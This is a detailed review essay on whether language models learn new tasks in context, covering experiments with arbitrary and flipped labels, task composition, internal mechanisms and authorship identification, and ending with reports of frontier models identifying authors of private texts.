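Experiments with random labels cannot distinguish selection from learning, so a better test uses a task that pretraining is unlikely to have contained. A Stanford AI Lab post cites an early example by Frieda Rong, in which GPT-3 learned almost perfectly to label sports as animals and vegetables as sports. This time the pairing in the demonstrations mattered. The post suggests that a concept may consist of several hidden variables, so a model could infer a new combination of familiar ones, such as sorting things into categories and swapping one set of names for another. Xie and colleagues had earlier raised a similar possibility, that a model learns operations such as copying and reordering and applies them to content it never saw them used on.

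Li, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *What Do Language Models Learn in Context?*, tested this combination view against its two rivals, plain task selection and meta-learning. In their version, which they call structured task selection, a model can chain known tasks together, feeding the output of one into the next:

```
P(answer | input) = Σ P(answer | middle) · P(middle | input)     (over all middle results)
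```

For example, a model might classify the review "cold movie" as "negative" and then translate "negative" into an arbitrary label such as "Ne". If it classifies correctly 90 per cent of the time and translates correctly 95 per cent of the time, the probability that it gives the right label is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.86. The second term is the probability that it makes both mistakes and they cancel out.

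The experiments used LLaMA 2 and three sets of texts, two of reviews and one of news stories. Li and colleagues first replaced only the labels, using fragments of Lorem Ipsum, a dummy Latin text. The 70-billion-parameter model scored near chance with few demonstrations. With more, its F1 score, a measure similar to accuracy that here gives every class equal weight, rose above 80 per cent, and on two of the three sets it matched the score with ordinary labels. A model that could only select tasks from pretraining should have stayed near chance, since pretraining almost certainly never paired these texts with these labels.

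They then restored the labels and changed the inputs, using a fixed function to turn each review or news story into unrelated text. They argued that a general learning algorithm should handle both changes equally well. The model stayed near or below chance, even with as many demonstrations as the prompt could hold. A logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier that used only which word fragments each text contained, reached about 50 per cent from the same demonstrations, while guessing would have reached 41 per cent.

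The contrast is less decisive than Li and colleagues suggest. When only the labels change, the reviews remain readable, and the model has to learn between two and four new names. When the inputs change, it has to learn which pieces of meaningless text go with which class, from a few dozen examples and without using its knowledge of the language. That is a much harder problem, as the logistic regression's poor score shows. The result counts against the idea that LLaMA 2 can learn any mapping a simple classifier can, but it is compatible with a learning algorithm that works only on inputs the model already represents well.

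A further test compared LLaMA 2 with linear regression. Li and colleagues assigned a random word to each of the ordinary label words, repeated this 500 times, and asked the model to reproduce each assignment from 32 demonstrations. Every tested word appeared in the prompt with its answer, so reliable copying would have been enough. The model scored about 93 per cent when there were two or four label words, but only 60 per cent when there were 14. A linear regression trained by gradient descent on the model's numerical codes for the words got almost every assignment right. The assignments that were hard for the model also differed from those that were hard for the regression, which is evidence against the idea that LLaMA 2 does the task by gradient descent on a linear model.

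### How strong the case for combination is

The evidence that models combine tasks is weaker than the evidence that they do more than select one. Li and colleagues found that the model's scores on reviews with arbitrary labels correlated with its scores on learning the word assignments alone, at roughly 0.3 to 0.4. Chaining would produce such correlations, but some words may also be hard for the model to output, which would lower both scores without any chaining.

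Familiar relations were also easier to learn than random assignments. With 14 label words, the model scored 96 per cent when each word mapped to a synonym, 85 per cent for antonyms and 60 per cent for random words. Prior knowledge therefore helps, but this is also consistent with the model learning the task from context, since some mappings are easier than others for any learning method.

Still, LLaMA 2 learned many random assignments, and proponents of the combination view have to identify the known tasks that make them up. Li and colleagues tentatively suggest chains of synonyms. A few steps lead from "positive" to "tang" and from "negative" to "or", and the model's scores fell as the chains got longer. But long enough chains can connect almost any two words. If every such pair counts as a combination of known tasks, the theory can explain any success after the fact and predicts very little.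 It needs a list of basic tasks and a limit on how many of them a model can chain. Li and colleagues admit that their formal account is incomplete, and they tested only one family of models.

They also class Xie and colleagues' theory as task selection, whereas Kossen and colleagues had listed it among theories that treat in-context learning as a general-purpose learning algorithm. Both descriptions are defensible, depending on how wide a range of tasks the prior covers, and allowing combinations of tasks widens that range.

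### Unfamiliar instructions and unsupported tasks

Tong and colleagues state the combination view more exactly, building on their distinction between an unfamiliar instruction and an unsupported task, which has a prior of zero.

For a known task with an unfamiliar instruction, they prove that demonstrations can outweigh the confusion, because the instruction misleads the model by a fixed amount while every informative demonstration adds evidence. In the simplest case the error with N demonstrations is at most

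```
β · e^(−αN) + ε
```

Here α measures how much evidence each demonstration adds, β covers effects that don't depend on N, and ε is the gap between the real model and the ideal Bayesian one. The pairs "Japan → Tokyo" and "France → Paris" fit both "capital" and "largest city", so they don't help distinguish the two tasks, and each multiplies the odds by 1. "Australia → Sydney" does distinguish them. The guarantee weakens if every demonstration comes with a different misleading instruction, because the confusion then grows along with the evidence.

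An experiment with Qwen3 showed the same pattern. The prompts contained three-digit sums in which a multiplication sign stood for addition. With up to 50 demonstrations, the model gradually settled on the right answer when the sign was always the same, but its predictions remained unstable when the sign varied between demonstrations. Tong and colleagues note that they cannot know whether Qwen3's training text ever used the signs this way, so the experiment is only an analogue of an instruction with zero probability.

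Demonstrations cannot raise a task's prior if it is zero, for the reason given earlier. But the model may still be able to do the task as a series of steps that each have a positive prior. It carries out one known task, writes down the result and uses it as the input to the next. It never has to assign any probability to the task as a whole.

The proof assumes that the model has learned a finite set of tasks and that every step is one of them. It also assumes that the demonstrations show all the intermediate results and are enough to identify each step reliably for every value that can occur along the way. Under these conditions, the total error is at most the sum of the errors of the steps, so one unreliable step can make the final answer wrong. Tong and colleagues analyse how a model follows a given decomposition. They do not address how it might find one, which could be most of the difficulty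 in a really new task.

One experiment tested this idea on small transformers that had learned only three tasks, x + 1, 2x and x − 3, all modulo 17 (keeping only the remainder after division by 17). The target task, 2x − 1, never occurred in training but results from applying the three tasks in that order. Starting from 5, for example, the steps give 6, 12 and 9. For comparison, another three-step sequence reached the same answers using x + 2 and 2x − 2, which the networks had never learned, and then x − 3.

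| Demonstrations | Error when answering directly | Error with trained steps | Error with untrained steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0.97 | 0.07 | 0.88 |
| 16 | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.90 |
| 64 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.90 |

The plan with untrained steps shows that writing out intermediate results is not enough. The direct answers look as if the networks only selected a trained task. Each of the three trained tasks agrees with 2x − 1 on at most one of the 17 possible inputs, so a network that applied the same one throughout would have an error of at least 0.94. With 64 demonstrations and only 17 possible inputs, the prompt would usually contain the answer to the query unless the inputs were very unevenly spread, yet the networks did not learn to copy it.

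In a more realistic test, Tong and colleagues gave Llama 3.2, a language model with 3 billion weights, extra training on six-digit addition and then asked it to add seven-digit numbers. One plan split off the last digit of each number, added the remaining six-digit numbers, multiplied the sum by 10 and added the last digits back. After practice on each step, the model did much better with this plan than without it. With a plan that still required seven-digit additions, it did worse than with no plan. Llama's pretraining text almost certainly contains some seven-digit sums, so the result is stronger evidence that reliable steps help than that a model can succeed at a task with a prior of zero.

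The failure of the direct answers is some evidence against the idea that models combine tasks automatically. The networks had learned all three steps and had plenty of demonstrations of the target, but their training had never required them to chain the steps, and they did not do so on their own. Ordinary text, by contrast, contains combined tasks, such as a summary in another language, so a model trained on it may learn to combine tasks within a single answer, as Li and colleagues believe LLaMA 2 does. A new combination could then be a new task instance, because pretraining covered combinations of that kind. If pretraining had contained the parts only separately, success on the new combination would be evidence that the model can handle a new task distribution.

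## Classification with meaningless and flipped labels

When the labels are "positive" and "negative", a model can sort film reviews without learning anything from the demonstrated pairs, because the label words already indicate that the task is about sentiment and which word suits an enthusiastic review. Replacing them with "foo" and "bar" removes this information. A model that ignores how the demonstrations pair reviews with labels can then only guess which label goes with which kind of review, so it should score about 50 per cent. A higher score means that it picked up something from the pairs. The reviews are still in ordinary English, however, and most of the dispute is about how much the model can still do with them.

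Flipped labels are a harder test because the demonstrations contradict the usual meanings of the label words. The model has to favour either what it learned in pretraining or what the prompt shows.

### Results by model size

Wei, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, ran both tests on seven standard classification datasets: film review sentiment, financial news sentiment, hate speech, subjective sentences, question types, duplicate questions, and entailment (whether one sentence follows from another). They tested five model families: OpenAI's GPT-3, InstructGPT and Codex, and Google's PaLM and Flan-PaLM. PaLM gives the cleanest comparison of sizes, since its versions with 8, 62 and 540 billion weights had the same training data. Flan-PaLM is PaLM after instruction tuning, which is further training on tasks phrased as instructions. Prompts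 normally contained 16 demonstrations per class, and the researchers used 100 test items per dataset.

With "foo" and "bar" as labels, small models did much worse than with ordinary labels, while the largest did only slightly worse. Large models also gained more from extra demonstrations. Size mattered most on the harder datasets. With eight demonstrations per class, the two smaller PaLM models were near chance on the entailment dataset and the largest was well above it. The two smaller Codex models were also near chance on that dataset, but the largest scored over 80 per cent. On film reviews, even small models could beat chance with few demonstrations.

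In the flipped-label test, Wei and colleagues flipped the labels in the demonstrations but not in the test items, so a low score means that the model followed the demonstrations. A model that normally scores 90 per cent would score 10 if it flipped every answer. One InstructGPT model, text-davinci-002, fell from 90.3 to 22.5 per cent, and PaLM got as low as 31. GPT-3 fell only to about chance, even at 175 billion weights, and the small models in the other families changed little. Wei and colleagues concluded that large models can override prior knowledge and that this ability emerges with scale.

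At the smallest size, the instruction-tuned Flan-PaLM beat PaLM by 9.6 points with meaningless labels, but no Flan-PaLM model fell below chance with flipped ones. Wei and colleagues inferred that instruction tuning strengthens a model's reliance on the meanings of label words more than its ability to learn from input-label pairs. The size of this effect must vary, since text-davinci-002 comes from a family that OpenAI had also tuned to follow instructions.

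Another test replaced text with lists of 16 whole numbers between 1 and 1,000. Each list's label depended on which side of a linear boundary it fell, and the prompt didn't give the equation or the threshold. With 16 demonstrations per class, the largest Codex model scored 69 per cent, which is 19 points above chance, and the smaller ones scored at most 9 points above. Knowledge of sentiment or entailment doesn't help here, so this is better evidence of learning from the pairs than the "foo" and "bar" results. But scoring 69 per cent doesn't require working out the boundary. If the boundary runs through the middle of the range, a program that copies the label of the closest demonstration would, by a rough calculation, be right about two times in three.

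### Separating recognition from learning

The same year, Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, used meaningless labels to measure task learning separately from task recognition. By their definition, recognition uses the inputs and the list of labels but not the way the prompt pairs them. They compared three kinds of prompt:

- correct ordinary labels, which allow both recognition and learning
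- random ordinary labels, which allow only recognition
- numbers, letters or symbols as labels, with no wording that hints at the task, which are meant to require learning

Even a digit can carry some meaning ("0" is loosely associated with "negative"), so each prompt used a new random assignment of labels to classes. The tests covered 16 datasets and models from three families (GPT-3, LLaMA and Meta's OPT), ranging from 350 million to 175 billion parameters.

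Scores with random labels stayed roughly flat as models grew and demonstrations were added. Even the smallest GPT-3 model scored about 10 points above chance with eight demonstrations. Scores with abstract labels started lower, but in large models they rose with the number of demonstrations. With 32 demonstrations, the largest models scored well above their random-label results. The largest GPT-3 and OPT models needed only 16 demonstrations to match their scores with correct ordinary labels, while the largest LLaMA model scored lower with abstract labels than with correct ordinary ones.

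A learning procedure would produce this rising curve, but the curve levels off where task recognition would predict. Correct ordinary labels consistently gave the best results, so the abstract labels only brought models up to what they could already do. Progress was also slower on entailment than on sentiment, where models are already stronger. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that a model might map the patterns in the prompt back to concepts from pretraining, which they say one could consider "an advanced form of 'task recognition'". Their term "task learning" refers to success under certain conditions, whatever the mechanism.

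### How far models follow flipped labels

Kossen and colleagues tested arbitrary labels, using "A" for negative and "B" for positive in some prompts and the reverse in others. The models learned both versions about equally well, as expected if they had no prior bias toward either. Arbitrary labels took more demonstrations to learn than ordinary labels but fewer than flipped ones.

Large LLaMA and Falcon models predicted flipped labels better than guessing would, but their confidence levelled off lower than with ordinary labels. Kossen and colleagues measured confidence by entropy, which is zero when a model is certain and highest when it considers all the classes equally likely. For LLaMA 2 with 70 billion weights, entropy at the longest prompt length was 0.17 higher with flipped labels on film reviews and 1.00 higher on news topics. With natural logarithms, the maximum is 0.69 for two classes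 and 1.39 for the four news topics, so the effect on news was very large. Telling the model that the labels were flipped helped in short prompts but made no difference in long ones.

The order of the demonstrations mattered too. When a prompt switched from ordinary to flipped labels partway through, predictions began to change immediately. Once the prompt contained equal numbers of each, predictions favoured the kind of label used nearest the query. A learner that weighed all the demonstrations equally would not favour either kind.

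Kossen and colleagues say their results contradict Wei and colleagues on both large and small models. Much of the disagreement is about what "override" means. Wei and colleagues count a model as overriding its prior knowledge if it gives the flipped answer clearly more often than not, while Kossen and colleagues require the old preference to disappear. It didn't disappear in Wei and colleagues' data either, since text-davinci-002 scored 22.5 per cent and would have scored 9.7 if it had flipped every answer. For small models, the choice of measure matters, as it did in the dispute over random labels. The two studies suggest that large models usually follow flipped labels, but less reliably than they follow ordinary labels.

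Kossen and colleagues thought that more demonstrations were unlikely to close the gap, but they couldn't check because their prompts already filled the models' context windows. Agarwal and colleagues (2024) tried much longer prompts. *In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) cites that work as evidence that many demonstrations can overcome a model's biases, while *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) cites it as evidence that smaller models struggle to override label meanings even with hundreds of demonstrations. Both descriptions can be true if the effect depends on model size. The levelling-off would then not be a fixed limit of in-context learning.

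Other tests disagree about how well models follow flipped labels:

- *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) repeated Wei and colleagues' experiment with 16 demonstrations. Flipped labels again swayed larger models more, both with and without instruction tuning.
- *From Introspection to Best Practices* (2024) put flipped answers into questions about images. With eight demonstrations, OpenAI's GPT-4o kept giving the factual answer, against the trend with size. The paper notes that this doesn't show GPT-4o was unable to pick up the flipped pattern.
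- *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) found that all its models learned flipped labels to some degree on tasks about understanding a given text. These included networks that don't use attention, though those with attention improved most with extra demonstrations.
- *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) used a puzzle about whether a series of steps leads back to the starting point, with "yes" and "no" swapped. Prompting alone did very badly, and fine-tuning did much better.

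Krishna Kumar drew the most negative conclusion, that small models "cannot flip their labels". He tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion weights, using at most eight demonstrations, and reported a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero. But this rate counts answers that match both the true label and its flipped version, which no answer can do. The share of answers that match the flipped label is more informative. An 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 model given eight flipped demonstrations matched the flipped label about 52 per cent of the time on two sets of film reviews. With correct demonstrations, it gave the true label more than 92 per cent of the time, so the flipped demonstrations changed many of its answers. Their effect was still growing as the number of demonstrations rose from one to eight. Each prompt also included an instruction to classify the review's sentiment, which a model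 followed by answering truthfully. The test therefore measures how a model resolves a conflict between the instruction and the demonstrations at least as much as what it can learn.

Further training can change how a model resolves this conflict. One method is symbol tuning, which fine-tunes a model on tasks whose labels are arbitrary symbols. Instruction tuning had weakened models' ability to follow flipped labels, and *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) found that symbol tuning restored it at every model size tested, although the tuning data contained no flipped labels. This suggests that models often fail to follow flipped labels because of how much weight they give to the label words, so such a failure is weak evidence that a model cannot learn the mapping. The results in this section are a poor guide to the strongest models of late 2026, since GPT-4o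 dates from 2024 and Krishna Kumar's largest model has only 12 billion parameters.

### Sorting by a known distinction, then copying

The main objection to the "foo" and "bar" results is the one that Wang and colleagues raise, that retrieval is enough. Suppose a prompt pairs "A joy from start to finish" with "bar" and "Two wasted hours" with "foo", and the query is "I laughed all evening". The model could proceed as follows:

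1. It registers that the query is favourable, using a distinction it learned in pretraining.
2. It finds a demonstration that is also favourable, "A joy from start to finish".
3. It copies that demonstration's label, "bar".

These steps would beat chance, although the demonstrations supply only the names.

There is evidence that language models copy in this way. In *Unveiling In-Context Learning*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2024) used three kinds of demonstration: some similar to the query in meaning, some similar in wording, and some chosen at random. They gave each kind a different unrelated label word. Models chose the labels of the similar demonstrations far more often than those of the random ones, and chose labels from demonstrations similar in meaning slightly more often than from those similar in wording. Zhao and colleagues also tested eight models of up to 40 billion weights on two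 datasets where, by their measure, the models did not recognise the task. On these datasets, the models copied the label of a similar demonstration if there was one, whether or not the label was correct. Otherwise, they tended to repeat the label of the first demonstration.

Long prompts may work in a similar way. Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, used ordinary labels and up to about 2,000 demonstrations. Going from 10 to 1,000 demonstrations raised the accuracy of a long-context version of Llama 2 by an average of 36.8 points across five datasets. Performance was nearly the same when each demonstration could attend only to others nearby, while the query could still attend to all of them. The model therefore did not need to combine all the demonstrations into one rule before reading the query, which suggests that extra demonstrations help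 mainly by making it more likely that one closely matches the query.

### Training a network to copy unfamiliar labels

Wang and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch to test whether this ability can come from training on similar problems. In their simplest experiment, a numbered table of vectors serves as the vocabulary. Each input is one of the first five entries, and its label is the entry s places further down, where s is fixed within a prompt but changes between prompts. A network can solve every prompt by finding an earlier copy of the query and repeating the label that followed it. Each network trained on 12.8 million prompts.

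A second experiment adds a classification step. To find the label's position in the table, the program multiplies the linear function w·x by 0.4, rounds down and adds s. If s is 3,000, an input with w·x = 6 gets entry 3,002, and one with w·x = −1 gets entry 2,999. The rounding sorts inputs into a few classes, much as reviews are sorted by sentiment, and s determines what the classes are called. With about 50 demonstrations, the right label almost always appears in the prompt.

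Finally, Wang and colleagues tested the networks trained on linear functions on a quadratic function, which squares each number in the input before weighting it.

| Test | Values of s in training, for three networks | Values of s unseen by all three | Result on unseen labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying only | 50–150, 50–250 or 50–450 | 10–20 and 500–600 | Better the wider the training range |
| Linear function, then copying | 100–200, 100–1,000 or 100–2,000 | 3,000–3,100 | Only the network with the widest range did well |
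| Quadratic function, then copying | Same networks | 3,000–3,100 | Failure, with no benefit from a wider range |

In the second and third tests, Wang and colleagues also tried values from 500 to 600, but these fall within the training ranges of two of the networks, so the range from 3,000 to 3,100 is a better test of unfamiliar labels.

A network can thus learn to use names it has never produced before if its training includes enough variety in names. In the quadratic test, the correct label is in the prompt, but the network still copies from the wrong demonstrations because it selects those with a similar value of the wrong function.

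For language models, these experiments show only that copying would be sufficient. The quadratic failure is also unsurprising, because a wider range of s adds variety only in names, not in functions. The failure doesn't show what would happen after training on a wide variety of functions, which is closer to the situation of a model trained on ordinary text.

Wang and colleagues therefore also tested Llama 3, with 8 billion weights. They sorted random words into ten classes by applying a random linear function to 30 of the 4,096 numbers that the model uses to represent each word. Llama 3 scored close to chance, which was 10 per cent. It did much better when the prompt repeated the same ten words and labels 20 times, so that it could copy the answers. To show that the classification problem is solvable, they trained a small transformer on problems of this kind, and it did well. Its problems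 were easier, though, because each word had only 20 numbers. Llama 3's task was also very demanding for a test of learning a new mapping, because the labels depended on an arbitrary function of 30 hidden numbers, unrelated to what the words mean. The result shows that Llama 3 can't learn every linear rule over the numbers it uses to represent words, but a model could fail this test and still learn simpler new distinctions.

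Another of their tests used sentences that a reader could sort by sentiment, subject or continent, with meaningless strings such as "RqF" as labels. With more demonstrations, the model's answers increasingly matched whichever of the three distinctions the prompt was using. The demonstrations can therefore indicate which familiar distinction matters, as well as supply names for the categories.

### The two steps inside a model

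If models first sort inputs and then name the categories, the two steps should be separable inside the network. Tao, Chen and Liu (2024), in *Inference and Verbalization Functions During In-Context Learning*, tried to separate them in four open models with 7 to 70 billion weights. They propose that an inference function first forms an internal code for the answer, and a verbalization function then turns that code into whichever label word the prompt uses.

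Their experiment uses two prompts about different test items. One has the labels "true" and "false", and the model answers "true". The other has "cat" for true and "dog" for false, and the model answers "dog". The researchers then run the second prompt again, but at one layer they replace the activity at its last position with the activity from the first prompt. If that activity holds an answer that doesn't depend on the label words, the model should now output "cat", which neither original run produced.

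On an entailment dataset, Google's Gemma 7B mostly still answered "dog" when the swap came before layer 18. The label sets included "foo" and "bar", and with nearly all of the sets, swaps at layers 18 to 20 made the model give the predicted word at least 70 per cent of the time. Later swaps increasingly produced "true", apparently because the model had already chosen a word. The other models showed the same sequence, as did tests on film reviews and news topics, although the pattern was less clear with four topics.

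The swapped activity might have carried the test item instead of an answer, leaving the later layers to solve the problem from scratch. To check this, Tao and colleagues kept the labels and changed the task, for example to telling government files from fiction. The results again suggested, though less consistently, that the earlier layers had computed an answer. The main experiment generally used only cases in which the model was at least 70 per cent accurate, so the findings describe how models succeed with odd labels, not how often they do. Tao and colleagues also say they cannot rule out similar examples in the training data.

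Liu's experiments show how the naming step can go wrong. Small models were asked whether a description fitted a dog or a cat, but every demonstration in the prompt was labelled "cat". When the description fitted a dog, accuracy fell to 12 per cent or less in all six models tested. In a Llama model with 1 billion weights, a method that reads out the word each layer favours still found "dog" in the middle layers nearly every time, but later layers replaced it. When the demonstrations instead carried a mixture of five nonsense words, four models gave "dog" a probability below 0.2 per cent and put 42 to 67 per cent on the five words. Liu concludes that models treat the labels in a prompt as a list of permitted answers. Together with Tao and colleagues' swaps, this is good evidence that a model can work out a familiar answer and then express it in words from the prompt, at least on classifications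 it already handles well.

### Which part of the task is new

The largest PaLM model scored well above chance on entailment when given 16 sentence pairs labelled "foo" or "bar". Sixteen pairs are far too few to teach entailment to a learner that knows nothing about it, so nearly all of the classification ability very likely came from pretraining.

The prompt has to supply much less information when the model already knows the classes. Two names can be assigned to two classes in only two ways, and one clear demonstration is enough to show which is correct. Six names can be assigned to six types of question in 720 ways, but six demonstrations, one of each type, would be enough to identify the correct assignment. In practice, models need more demonstrations because they also have to work out which distinction the labels follow, and because they use the demonstrations imperfectly.

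A more demanding test disguises the inputs, as Li and colleagues did. In *ICL CIPHERS*, Fang, Mishra and colleagues (2025) replaced only some of the input words. In one version, they always replaced each chosen word with the same other word, so "school" might become "apple" throughout, and a model could in principle decode the substitution. In the control version, they replaced each occurrence with a different random word, which made decoding impossible. They measured learning by the difference between a model's scores on the two versions.

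With 20 demonstrations, four models with 7 to 9 billion weights gained between 3.0 and 7.6 points from the consistent replacement on two sets of reviews. The gap did not grow in a 70-billion-weight model. Copying could explain part of it, because Fang and colleagues chose demonstrations that shared replaced words with the query. A model could match "apple" in the query with "apple" in a demonstration and repeat that demonstration's label without decoding the word. Copying helps little in multiple-choice questions, where the label is only the position of the right answer. Seven of the eight differences on those questions were 2.2 points or less, including two that were slightly negative. The exception was a gain of 9.5 points for Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 on one dataset, which is harder to explain by copying.

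When only the label words change, the model has to learn which unfamiliar name goes with which familiar class. A model that does so has learned something from the examples in the prompt that it could not have learned in pretraining. But quizzes with answers marked "A" and "B", and tables that code their categories as 0 and 1, pose the same kind of problem. Success with "foo" and "bar" is therefore good evidence that a model can handle a new task instance, in which the prompt renames classes it already knows. It is weak evidence that the model can handle a new task distribution, because the model never has to draw a boundary it could not already draw. Flipped labels keep the same boundary but conflict with the usual names, so they mainly measure how strongly the model sticks to those names.

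## Identifying the author of private messages

Kossen and colleagues also designed a task in which the model would have to learn from the prompt how the classes differed, and not just their names. Two of the paper's three authors had exchanged private messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, and the models had to identify which of the two wrote each message.

The researchers took the last 151 messages in the exchange and removed 42 that were links, article summaries, missed-call notifications or meeting notes. That left 58 messages from one person and 51 from the other. Consecutive messages from the same person counted separately. The researchers cut messages off at 200 characters, but the median length was 68. Typical examples are "No problem!" and "Would 10.30am on Tuesday work?" The researchers kept the collection private, partly so that future models could not train on it.

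Each prompt listed messages in random order, each followed by the sender's first name. A language model predicts every part of a prompt from the text before it, so a single pass produces a prediction for every name, starting with no demonstrations and ending with a full prompt. Kossen and colleagues averaged the results over 500 random selections of messages. Always naming the more frequent sender would be right 53 per cent of the time.

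In the three LLaMA 2 models, accuracy and log likelihood both rose with more demonstrations, and larger models did better. Of the ten models in the paper, which had 7 to 70 billion weights, only Falcon-7B-Instruct, the instruction-tuned version of the smallest Falcon model, did no better than guessing. The untuned version of the same size beat guessing, so size alone doesn't explain the failure. Instruction tuning may have weakened the model's use of the demonstrations, but one small model is weak evidence for that.

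The paper plots accuracy as curves, gives no scores in the text, and claims only that the models beat guessing. Averaging over 500 runs evens out the effects of which demonstrations were chosen and their order, but every run uses the same 109 messages. With so few messages, a score near 50 per cent has a standard error of about 5 points as an estimate of a model's accuracy on other messages from the same two people. Other pairs of people could be much easier or harder to tell apart.

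### From private messages to a new task

Kossen and colleagues argue that because the messages were private, and therefore not in the training data, the models could not have known how these two people write to each other. They conclude that the task was "truly novel" and that the models must have learned it from the prompt.

The messages were very likely absent from the training data. The words "No problem!" must occur there many times, but not as a message from this person to this colleague. The models also very likely did not know the two people's private writing styles, although both have published papers, and some of their habits may carry over from public to private writing.

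Whether this task counts as novel depends on what has to be new about it. Kossen and colleagues grant that a model could have "some general notion" of authorship identification, but they claim that the specific link between messages and names is new. Wang and colleagues reply that the pretraining text may have included authorship identification tasks, in which case this would be a new task from a familiar distribution. They see no conflict with their own results, because they never claimed that models fail on new task instances.

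Pretraining text very probably contains such tasks, in published datasets and elsewhere. Many emails end with the sender's name, and chat logs and forum pages show a name beside every post. A network will predict these names better if it can infer from the wording who is writing. To do so, it has to learn each participant's habits from earlier posts and use them to identify who wrote a later one, as the Slack prompts also required.

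| What could be new | Was it new to these models? |
|---|---|
| The messages | Yes, apart from stock phrases |
| The link between each person's writing and a label | Almost certainly |
| The family of two-author problems | Probably not |

In the linear example from the first section, this corresponds to an arrow that lies inside the cone but was never used in training. The model can already recognise greetings, formality and punctuation, but it must work out from the demonstrations which of these features separate the two people. That is harder than learning what "foo" and "bar" stand for, because the model has no existing boundary between the two people's messages. The experiment is therefore better evidence of task learning than the tests with meaningless labels, though only of learning a new task instance.

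A simple rule may have been enough to tell the two people's messages apart, so a model might need to learn very little to beat guessing. Kossen and colleagues print six of the messages, three from each person. Two of the three from one person end in an exclamation mark, and none of the other person's do. A rule based only on that mark would label five of the six correctly, though six messages are too few to show that it would work on all 109.

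### Other ways to tell two people apart

A model could also name the right person without using writing style at all. A control experiment could test each of the other cues.

| Possible cue | Control | Reported for the messages? |
|---|---|---|
| Topic and vocabulary | Have both people write about the same subjects | No |
| Names in greetings | Delete them from the messages | No |
| Message length | Measure how well length alone predicts the sender | No |
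| Resemblance to a demonstration | Take demonstrations and queries from different conversations | No |
| The two people's public writing | Swap the names, or use letters instead | Yes |

Topic is probably the most serious of these. In *Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer* (2026), a classifier identified the author of a research abstract 53.2 per cent of the time. It still did so 31.0 per cent of the time, far above chance, when the researchers replaced the abstracts with neutral-style versions that kept the content. Two colleagues also have different things to write about. In the sample messages, one mentions a vacation and a coming trip, while the other proposes a meeting time and worries about finding a free room. Two of the paper's three authors jointly advised the project, so at least one of the correspondents was an adviser, and a difference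 in roles could have made their messages easier to tell apart.

Removing the links, article summaries and meeting notes probably removed some topic cues. Shuffling probably introduced others, because two messages from the same conversation could become a demonstration and a query. *EDITORS Know Your Style! Editing LoRA Subspaces for Stylistic Attribution and Imitation* (2026) points out that a method that relies too much on content may fail when an author changes the subject. Using demonstrations from one month and queries from another would show whether that happens here.

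The paper gives message lengths for the whole collection but not for each person. If one person usually sends two words and the other usually sends two sentences, predicting the author from length alone would beat guessing. Cutting messages off at 200 characters affects only the longest ones, so most of that difference would remain.

There is some evidence that the models do not just copy the label of the most similar demonstration, but it comes from film reviews. Kossen and colleagues gave models ten demonstrations, one of which was an exact copy of the query. The models still made some mistakes and became perfectly accurate only when four of the ten were copies. Copying could matter more with the Slack messages, since the models have no strong prior about who wrote them.

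The check on public writing was more direct, because a model that recognised the two people from their publications should do well with the correct first names and start below chance when the names are swapped. In the LLaMA 2 models, accuracy was very similar with correct names, swapped names and the letters A and B. The larger models did slightly prefer the correct names. Kossen and colleagues suggest that this is because some messages greet the other person by name, which presumably identifies the sender. Slight knowledge of the two people's public writing could have the same effect, and deleting the names from the messages would help separate the two explanations.

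The experiment did not control for topic or length, and if the models relied on either, it is not evidence that they learned two writing styles. They would still have had to learn from the demonstrations which topics or lengths went with which label, since nothing else in the prompt links a letter to a person. The models would already have had the distinction only if they had prior knowledge of the two people, which the label swaps make unlikely for LLaMA 2.

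### What current models can do without demonstrations

By late 2026, a model could sometimes identify a text's author even if the text had been kept private. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models one text at a time and asked who wrote it. The models had no web access, writing samples or list of candidates. One collection contained 15,136 anonymous reviews written for a machine learning conference in 2020 and never published. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer, out of 3,342 people, for 55 per cent of them. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol managed 22 per cent, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an open-weight model, 5 per cent.

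A model's ability to identify an author depends heavily on how much of that person's writing it has seen. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 named the author of 92 per cent of new stories by writers it described as very familiar, but of under 2 per cent of texts by people it described as completely unfamiliar. Text length may also matter. In a smaller private collection, Fable 5.2 identified who wrote 68 per cent of ordinary reviews and 31 per cent of much shorter summary reviews, but the short ones came from only two people, who may have been harder to identify.

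Informal tests show the same dependence on public writing. The journalist Kelsey Piper reports in The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again* that Claude Opus 4.7 named her from 125 words of an unpublished draft. It failed to identify friends of hers who had published little. When she gave it chat messages from one of these friends, it named two other members of the same channel, both close friends of the writer. Piper attributes this to people picking up habits of style from those around them.

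Facts about a person can help identify them as much as style can. In *A case study on truesight capabilities of Claude Opus 4.7*, Järviniemi gave the model the same text 30 times. It gave the correct name 12 times and named another Finnish member of the same online forum 17 times. In nearly half of the runs, its written reasoning included rejecting a further candidate because he was not Finnish. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) built a system that matches accounts to people largely through such details, including their interests and careers.

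Attribution is harder when the labels give no information about the authors. Habib, Adewumi and colleagues (2026), in *Author Representation Strategies for Zero-Shot Authorship Attribution*, asked three fairly small open models to assign blog posts to anonymous author labels without any samples of the authors' writing. With three authors, the best model labelled 13 of 30 posts correctly (43.3 per cent), where guessing would average 10. With 15 authors, it scored 8.0 per cent, against 6.7 per cent for guessing. No model could do much better, because nothing in the prompt connected a label with a style.

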